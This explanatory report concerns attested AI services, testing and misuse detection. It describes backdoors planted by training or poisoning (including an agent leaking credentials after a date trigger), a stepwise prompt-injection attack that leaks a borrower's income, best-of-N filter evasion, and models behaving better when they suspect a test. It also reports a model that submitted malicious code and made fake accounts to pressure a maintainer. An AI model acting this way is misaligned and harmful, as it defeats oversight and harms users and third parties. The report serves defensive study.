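Suppose researchers pick *n* requests at random from those that users send, and the model handles all of them well. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with random checks for a substituted model. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, by what statisticians call the *rule of three*. At a rate of 0.03%, a service that handles 100 million requests would fail 30,000 times. To show with the same confidence that it would fail no more than about once, the researchers would need 300 million tests without a failure.

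The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is hard to arrange in a private service, because nobody may read the real requests to sample them. Researchers have to invent test requests, and they tend to leave things out. Dittmar and colleagues used only English questions in their benchmarks, to save tokens. Tests like these wouldn't reveal that a model gave worse advice to borrowers who wrote in Vietnamese.

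Random tests are unlikely to find a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. If the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities. Researchers who put a random ten-letter string into each of 10,000 tests would have less than one chance in 14 billion of finding it. If the trigger is a future date, ordinary tests before that date will not set it off.

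### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Sometimes even a smarter search for the trigger can't help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

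The method uses digital signatures. The company creates a key pair, builds the public key into the classifier, and keeps the private key. In simplified form, the classifier then follows this rule:

```
if small details of the application contain
        a valid signature on the rest of it:
    give the answer the company wants
otherwise:
    give the original classifier's answer
```

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Running more tests or choosing them cleverly doesn't help. Someone who obtains a few doctored applications still can't produce a new one.

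The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, but not that any particular algorithm is secure. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, is enough. A flaw in one signature algorithm would therefore not rule out such backdoors, since the company could use another.

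The proof also assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. If the bank could examine the classifier's weights, it might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed two more backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. For these, the company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting the change would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe cannot feasibly be solved.

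These two constructions apply to much simpler networks than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that they need a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike those of a pre-trained model. Bogdanov and colleagues add that one of the two gives the company no real advantage, because an outsider can fool the classifier at least as well without the secret.

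One backdoor construction works for networks with many layers, and even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one. It requires a fixed, random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but their method relies on a program-scrambling technique that is far too slow to use.

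If outsiders can only send questions to an attested assistant, no practical amount of testing can rule out a backdoor built in by the company that trained the model. When the weights are public, outsiders can also examine the model itself, and these proofs don't show that a company could practically hide a backdoor in a modern language model from all of them.

### Backdoors planted through training data

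A model may also have a backdoor that the company that trained it doesn't know about. Models learn from huge amounts of web text, and anyone can add to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents where a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

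Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned documents, then trained each one further on clean data to turn it into an agent. The most effective documents presented the rule the models were meant to learn as plain fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix.

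One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts containing such a path. It did as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests and never ran the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. The attack's success rate rose with model size, but Hu and colleagues couldn't afford to test whether the trend continues to frontier models, which are much larger.

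A company that publishes a model can plant a backdoor with much less effort. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned agents to work normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, in at least 99.6% of requests, the agents did what the user asked and also uploaded the user's credentials to a stranger. When the models were set to give their most likely output, no reply mentioned the upload. The larger of the two models matched the original's average score on 18 benchmarks.

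Suppose the budgeting app had used this agent inside a TEE. Researchers could have tested it throughout 2025 and found nothing wrong. On January 1, 2026, the hash would still have matched, and every borrower's phone would have accepted the server.

### Scanning the weights for a trigger

Publishing the weights does make some backdoors easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits three common traits of backdoored models:

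- They tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can be prompted to repeat fragments of them, including the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it exactly.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on clean models, but only 13 were tested, so the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when a trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code. A backdoor that made a model recommend one lender in many different wordings could therefore be hard to detect.

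*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which surfaced phrases about deployment from a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator decide where to look. Researchers have also trained simple detectors that use a model's internal signals to predict misbehavior without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that these detectors almost perfectly separated bad from normal behavior in models built for such experiments. A provider could run one inside the TEE, where it could raise an alarm without revealing the prompt to anyone.

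Theory also gives some reason for optimism. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only supply training examples, some with the trigger and some without. If those examples teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can train a trigger detector the same way. If the trigger is too complex to learn from examples, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern.

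The argument doesn't cover a company that tampers with the weights or the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues describe. It also depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger, which may be impossible to get before the first attack.

### Flattery and arbitrary choices

Most bad advice doesn't require anyone to sabotage the model. Besides examining PCC's tokens, Dittmar and colleagues tested its model's behavior between July 2025 and early March 2026. Apple announced a new model in January, but PCC was still running the old one when the tests ended, so the results don't describe the later models based on Gemini technology.

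Researchers gave a model a personality questionnaire that asks about the same trait in opposite ways. The model tended to agree with everything, saying both that it preferred working in a group and that it preferred working alone. Researchers call this tendency to please the user *sycophancy*. It could harm a borrower who asks, "This offer looks fair, doesn't it?" She can check by asking in a new conversation whether the same offer looks like a bad deal. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence that the offer is fair.

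The researchers next gave four models 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one victim instead of others. PCC's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek disagreed on 14 of them. Small details changed the answers. All four chose to kill one cat to save five lobsters, but not if the cat was named Henry. When the prompt added that Henry was sometimes unpleasant, three of them chose to kill him. Only PCC's model chose to kill a cat named Catzilla.

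The cat examples show that an irrelevant detail can reverse a model's decision. A lender who writes the email can choose such details, for example by giving the loan a friendly name. However, one set of answers from each model is weak evidence about its values, and assistants will not have to steer trolleys in practice.

In the last test, the model had to choose between job applicants whose résumés were identical except for their names. It declined, on the grounds that the applicants were equally qualified. When the researchers forced it to choose, it always picked the first résumé, whatever the name. Dittmar and colleagues see this as an improvement over the racial preferences that an earlier investigation found in ChatGPT's rankings. The rule is still arbitrary, and an employer who listed applicants alphabetically would favor people whose names come early in the alphabet. If a borrower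 asked the model to choose between two equally good loans, its answer might depend on the order in which she pasted them.

The model was also less accurate than its competitors. On a common test of general knowledge, the researchers found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview outscored it by 16.7% to 22.8%. On harder questions about biology and health, PCC's model sometimes gave several answers when it should have given one. A user could reasonably accept less accuracy for more privacy, but she can't learn from an attestation how much she is giving up.

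### How well models can persuade

A model can also mislead people because someone has instructed it to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had not had such a conversation.

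The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. More than a third of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which can mislead people who judge advice by how well informed it sounds.

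*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. When the researchers limited a model to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Much of that advantage therefore seems to come from how much information a model can supply.

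In the same project, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to a charity. All these experiments measure what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade. They don't show that an assistant will push its own opinions without being told to.

### Sponsored advice in a private system

Companies have an obvious reason to give such instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

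| How the service promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

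The detection score measures how accurately participants could name the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. The labels made people more likely to notice the promotion, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Choosing a free book is a minor decision, and people may be more careful when choosing a loan. They may also be more desperate. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the models that recommended payday lenders were answering a user in financial distress.

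This can happen without the lender or the company seeing the borrower's messages. The company can put a standing instruction in the attested software to favor sponsors, and send the current list of sponsors to the TEE as ordinary data, like exchange rates. The model then reads the private email, picks the sponsor that best fits it, and writes the recommendation. The lender pays to be on the list and learns about the borrower only when she applies. Unless the measurement covers the list, the company can change it every day without changing the attestation.

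Privacy also makes such steering harder to investigate. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing a shopping assistant is difficult without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. A system like PCC keeps no record of conversations, so researchers can't check later whether thousands of borrowers received the same slanted advice. They have to pose as borrowers and collect the answers themselves.

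#### What personal information adds

A private assistant may know much more about its user than a website does. Klosowski writes in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (2026) that the new Siri is better at finding details on the phone because it has deeper access to the phone's contents. People also tell an assistant more when they believe that nobody else can read what they say. A model instructed to sell loans could use a message about overdue rent to choose when to offer the user a loan and how to argue for it.

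The evidence that this would work is mixed. In the 2025 political experiments, giving models information about the participants, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which GPT-4, with personal information about its opponents, was about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters. None of these experiments gave a model months of someone's private messages or involved a financial decision. Memory that persists on a server, as in Google's planned system, would give a model more information about its user.

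Users have at least one easy defense, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table before asking for a recommendation. Maier and colleagues told models to favor sponsored flights that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user asked for the table first, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero for two OpenAI models. The borrower could likewise ask for a table listing the offer's total cost beside other lenders' rates. This helps only if the model has good alternatives to list. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparisons to solve the payday loan problem, and think the solution depends on training models to refuse.

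### Instructions hidden in the email

The lender doesn't need a deal with the company if he can give the model instructions himself. With prompt injection, he puts them in the email. The worst result for an assistant that only writes answers is bad advice. An assistant that can also search the phone and open web pages could send him the borrower's data:

1. The lender adds a line in white type to his email. It tells AI assistants to find the reader's latest payslip, then look up the current interest rate on the lender's website and include the reader's income in the web address.
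2. The borrower asks whether the offer is fair. Her phone checks the attestation, encrypts the email and sends it to the TEE.
3. The model treats the hidden line as part of its task and searches her files for the payslip.
4. The model requests the lender's page, using an address that contains her income.
5. The lender's server records the address and returns an interest rate.
6. The assistant tells the borrower the rate.

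The privacy protections all work during this attack. The host can't read the email, and encryption protects her income data on its way to the lender. The data leaves through web access, which the approved software is supposed to have because an assistant that can't open web pages is much less useful. The lender now knows how much she earns and can adjust his offer.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organization's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the instructions could make it put confidential text into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send the text out by loading the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew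 of no affected customers. Copilot was not an attested service, but attestation would not have stopped the attack, since Copilot's own software carried it out.

Prompt injection can also set off a backdoor. Hu and colleagues placed a row of ten rare punctuation marks in text that accompanied an unrelated task, such as a support ticket. The marks made their poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent run the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of the prompts. The text contained no instruction, so a filter looking for suspicious commands would have found nothing.

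### Limiting what the assistant can do

One defense is to train models to rank their instructions, so that the operator's come before the user's and text from an email or web page comes last. This lowers the risk, but the model still has to recognize which text is which. Maier and colleagues point out that sponsored recommendations depend on this same priority for the operator's instructions. A model that reliably ignores instructions in the lender's email may still follow the operator's instructions to favor that lender if the two companies have a deal.

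Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control the agent's actions, because an attack has to end in some action whatever caused it. They list several ways to do this:

- Run the agent in a restricted environment with only the permissions the task needs.
- Allow only approved actions.
- Ask the user to confirm risky ones.
- Have a separate classifier check each action before it happens.

For the loan question, a rule could limit the assistant to web pages on a list of official sites, or cut off its web access once it has read a stranger's email. Either rule would stop the borrower's income from reaching the lender, but would also prevent the assistant from looking up the lender's terms. Users can also limit which apps and files the assistant may search, which reduces what an attacker could reach but leaves the assistant with less information for its answers.

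Asking users to confirm an agent's actions works only if they read what they confirm. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users review each action at first, then start approving automatically after the agent has been right many times. A request to open the lender's website would look harmless to a borrower who had just asked about the lender, unless the phone showed her that the address contained her income.

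Their own defense is a two-stage monitor. A small classifier screens every action in about four milliseconds and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, or one or two false alarms a day for an agent that takes 100 actions daily. However, all the malicious actions used the same upload command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch an attacker who disguised the theft as a search for interest rates.

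The monitor has to read private conversations, so in an attested service it would have to run on the phone or inside the TEE. The measurement should cover the monitor so that the operator can't secretly switch it off.

Restricting the assistant's actions doesn't protect its advice. If the planted line is only an instruction to call the offer reasonable, the assistant gives the wrong answer without taking any suspicious action. The phone's model could pass on only the loan's terms, which would keep the planted line from reaching the larger model and reveal less about the borrower. But the line could still cause the phone's model to enter the wrong rate.

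## Testing a model's behavior inside attested hardware

A test can provide evidence of whether a model gives sound advice about loans, which a hash can't. Suppose a consumer group writes 1,000 loan offers, some of them ruinous, to find out how often the budgeting app's model recommends a bad one. The group won't show its questions to the company that owns the model, because the company could train on them, and the company won't hand over its weights. Even if they agreed on a test, the borrower couldn't tell whether the app later used the model that passed. A TEE can help with all three problems by running the secret questions on the secret weights and signing the score.

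### How to produce a signed score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol for such tests. For the loan questions, it would work like this:

1. The consumer group and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The company checks a TEE's attestation and encrypts its weights to the TEE's public key. The group does the same with the test program and the questions.
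3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area that keeps the model and the test program away from the software that signs the result.
4. The test program outputs one overall score, which leaves little room to smuggle out weights or questions. The TEE signs the score and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. Later, a server loads the company's weights into another TEE to answer borrowers. The software there compares their hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ.
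6. The phone checks this server's attestation, which includes the signed result, before it sends the loan email.

In simplified form, the TEE signs

H(*weights*) ‖ H(*test program and questions*) ‖ *score*

If the hardware and the signing software are sound, the phone can accept that a program with this hash ran these weights on these questions and computed this score, and that the server now holds the same weights.

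The borrower can't read the questions, so she relies on the group and the regulator to have chosen good ones. She also can't tell from one signature how many times the company ran the test. Repeated runs can give different scores because models pick words partly at random. When Schnabl and colleagues ran one compressed model on three machines, it gave toxic answers to 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the same 500 prompts. A company that could repeat a test privately could publish only its best result. In this protocol the group has to supply the questions for each new TEE, so it can limit the number of runs and report them all.

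A signature doesn't make a small test more precise either. A rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic answers out of 500, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1.2% to 4.2% on similar prompts.

The two sides could repeat the test on TEEs from different manufacturers, so that people who distrust one manufacturer can rely on another. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the score more trustworthy but the weights and questions less safe, because a single broken TEE could leak either.

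### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's TEEs. These had no protected GPU, so the model ran slowly on ordinary processors.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Processor without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE more than doubled the cost, because it needed a larger machine. Compared with the GPU, it cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is the ratio between the last two rows.)

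Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the original scored 58.9% on the GPU, where it also had a different context size. Their protocol can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that a company can test the compressed model and serve the original. The gap between the scores is a reason to be wary of doing so.

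*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses newer hardware, an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, to attest to evaluations, fine-tuning, compression and chat sessions. The measured overhead was less than 11% for common operations. When data is too large for protected memory, the software hashes each record as it reads it from the disk and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. This prevents a host from swapping records unnoticed while the program samples them at random. The design doesn't cover physical attacks.

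*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that regulators could also use attestation to check that a developer had not trained on a prohibited dataset or exceeded a limit on computing power. In April, it described GPU protection as restricted to one chip. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs show that this limit no longer applies to models that fit on one server.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a later pilot with a commercial model. Researchers from Google, the benchmark organization MLCommons and three other groups ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, inside an H100 TEE on Google Cloud. They describe the pilot as the first to keep both a company's frontier-class model and another organization's test secret. Google owned both the model and the data center, so keeping the test secret from Google depended on nobody there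 tampering with the machine.

Some checks involve reading a company's private files instead of questioning its model. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes having an AI agent read them under attestation, and suggests the method for the outside assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A company could hide instructions to the agent in its files, as the lender did in his email. But the audit fixes a hash of the files at the start, so the company would have to plant the instructions beforehand.

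### Proof that a safety filter ran

A company could pass a test with a safety filter switched on and then switch it off to save money. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users detect this. Such a filter, or *guardrail*, is software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. The guardrail's code is public, but the developer's agent stays secret.

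The TEE first measures a program that contains the guardrail. That program then loads the agent and passes every request and answer through the guardrail. With each answer, the TEE signs the measurement and

H(*request* ‖ *answer*)

A user can compare the measurement with the public code and confirm that this answer came through that guardrail.

The researchers tried changing the guardrail's code, the attestation and the answer, and verification correctly failed every time. The protection made answers and guardrail checks 25–38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. A server large enough for the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small server that could run the agent without a TEE.

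The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The other guardrail, a fact-checker, caught 81% of false answers but also rejected 39% of true ones. Each unsafe answer that a guardrail missed could still have carried a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

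Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test misleading answers on his own copy and revise them until they pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that offers false advice with a genuine proof attached, and they warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail, and suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions.

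Like other attested proxies, the test setup couldn't attest to the model that answered, because it reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The design also lets the developer read requests, so it wouldn't keep the borrower's email private unless someone combined it with encryption to the TEE.

### A record of one decision

A score describes a model's average performance, but someone with a complaint needs evidence about one case. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a signed record for public agencies that use a model to help judge grant applications. For each application, the record includes:

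- hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the full input to the model;
- a measurement of the model, the scoring rules and the prompt;
- the output, its hash and the time.

The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, rules and prompt before it starts, so it can't quietly change them later. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of hashes, since an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

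Applicants have the same motive as the lender to hide instructions in a document, so the design removes invisible text and records anything suspicious. This cleaning happens outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat it on the original file to confirm that the agency didn't remove anything else.

A budgeting app could give the borrower a similar record. If she later complained to a regulator, the record could show whether the model had received the paragraph about late fees. She would have to keep it herself, because a private service would have deleted its copy.

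Bicakci did not build a prototype or measure costs. He states that the record doesn't establish that the model is accurate or unbiased, or that the scoring rules are sound. If the agency applied a flawed rule to everyone, each record would still be valid.

### From the test to the service people use

The service may use the tested weights with a different system prompt. Schnabl and colleagues ran their toxicity test with a prompt instructing the model to be a helpful assistant. If the budgeting app used the same weights with a prompt to promote payday lenders, the model's hash would still match the one listed with the toxicity score.

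One remedy is to attest to the system prompt too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signature that ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. A phone could then compare the prompt's hash with the hash of the prompt used in the test. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds that reproducing an output exactly also requires the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator.

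Tools can change the result as much as instructions can. If the consumer group tests the model without web access, the model can't send a borrower's income to a lender, so it will get a perfect score for not doing so, even if it would send the income once the app gave it a browser.

A test can also place fewer restrictions on a model than the service does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, including open internet access and the removal of some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (August 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 such runs. The institute had switched off safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. The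 runs therefore show what the model can do without those safeguards, but they don't measure how often the customer product fails.

Even with identical settings, the questions may miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can also behave differently when a request looks like a test. The host doesn't have to swap anything, and the hash stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a fraction *a* of the tests, the measured rate is

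(1 − *a*) × *p*

With *p* at 10% and *a* at 90%, the signed score would report a failure rate of 1%.

In the most serious of the nine runs, Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This run led AISI to investigate the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

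Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, in none of 300. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this drop came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test, because the possibility of a behavior test appeared in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs and much more often in that of the newer Anthropic models. A signed score would make the drop look like a great improvement in behavior.

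A model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as a behavior test in 45% of its answers. Because recognition can go unmentioned, nobody can reliably measure *a* and use it to correct the score.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that its tools were returning made-up results. It might have been more careful with targets it believed were real. But Mythos 5 often insisted that the real maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are fake. A good score deserves less weight if the model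 suspects a test.

The researchers also found that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions. They replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, including that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would do harm. But when it simply continued the task with 16 clarifications in its notes, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

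These experiments concern hacking, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to other tasks. But a model that correctly labels a loan as ruinous might still apply for the loan when a user asks it to find $5,000 by Friday. If the app can submit applications, the consumer group should include that task in its test.

### What to ask for

A buyer or regulator who receives a signed score should ask for:

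- the hash of the tested weights, and confirmation that the user's device checks it against the served model before sending a prompt;
- the test program, a hash of the questions, and the name of whoever chose them;
- the system prompt, sampling settings, tools and filters in the test, with any differences from the live service;
- the date and the results of every run, including failed ones;
- for agents, how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test;
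- a new test after each update.

The last request applies even if only the system prompt or a filter has changed, since the weights' hash would stay the same.

Repeating a short test is cheap. If each of the consumer group's 1,000 questions used 1,000 tokens, Schnabl and colleagues' slow prototype would need about six days and $58 to run them. The same test would take under an hour and a half and cost $1.20 on their unprotected GPU. A larger model would cost more to test, but a company that updates its model every month could probably afford to test it just as often.

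## Detecting misuse when no one may read the requests

A model that passes every test will still help some people do harm, because many harmful projects consist of ordinary requests. The scammer who wrote the loan offer needs a polite letter and a believable fee schedule, which honest lenders also ask for. AI companies try to stop people like him by reading requests, linking the suspicious ones and closing the account behind them. The privacy techniques in the earlier sections interfere with each of these steps.

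| Step | What the company needs | What takes it away |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a request | Text that its staff can open | Attested inference keeps staff out, and ZDR leaves nothing to open later |
| Linking requests over time | A stored history with an address or account in common | ZDR leaves no history, and a relay hides the address |
| Stopping the user | An account to close | Blind-signed tokens separate the request from the account |

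OpenPCC is an open standard for private AI services. Its announcement on the Cloud Security Alliance website calls for services that store no prompts and keep every user anonymous. Such a service couldn't tell whether fifty requests came from one scammer or fifty different people.

Software still has to read a request to answer it, so a filter can read it too. In 2026, AI companies disagreed about what such a filter may store and to whom it may report.

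### Harm divided into innocent requests

A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests evaluates each one in isolation. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but the two together could point to a planned attack.

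Suppose one user in 100,000 is preparing a loan scam that takes five requests, and each request is six times as common among scammers as among other users. After *n* of these requests,

odds that the user is a scammer = starting odds × 6^*n*

One request raises the probability to only about 0.006%. All five raise it to about 7%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a ban. The real figure would be lower because the formula treats the requests as independent, but an honest lender who asks one of these questions will often ask the others.

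Memory of earlier requests also helps stop people who keep retrying. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from August 2026, describes "best-of-N" attacks, in which someone rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of blocking each version, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. A system that kept a record of blocked attempts could intervene long before the 300th.

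Two other problems appear only over time. An AI agent may keep working after its user has told it to stop. A thief may use a company's stolen password to send requests that each look normal but don't match the company's usual traffic.

### The dispute over 30 days of storage

Anthropic's first solution was to store conversations for 30 days. From June 2026, it required this of businesses that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they already had a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic could keep content it flagged for up to two years, and its approved reviewers could read that content through a logged process.

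Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the reasons for the rule. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each exchange right after checking it can't compare them. Anthropic had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it involving stolen customer credentials. It said it wasn't storing the data for training. In an August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success". Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it went ahead despite those risks, but it may still be wrong.

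Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have duties of confidentiality. Stored conversations can also be stolen or demanded by a court, as OpenAI's users learned in 2025.

OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention (ZDR). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), it agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but disagreed that its staff needed access to the text. It previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that would look for patterns automatically and send OpenAI only a narrow signal.

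In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers. EFS lets a business keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so Anthropic temporarily lacks their conversation history, which it had called essential.

The two companies are closer than their announcements suggest, because OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR. OpenAI's documentation for developers lists these arrangements:

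| Arrangement | When it applies | What happens to prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unless OpenAI has approved another arrangement | OpenAI may log them for up to 30 days, and longer in some cases |
| ZDR | The customer applies and OpenAI approves | OpenAI leaves them out of its monitoring logs |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer also sets up its own storage | The customer stores them, and automated systems check them |
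| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a particular model and customer | OpenAI stores them in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it |
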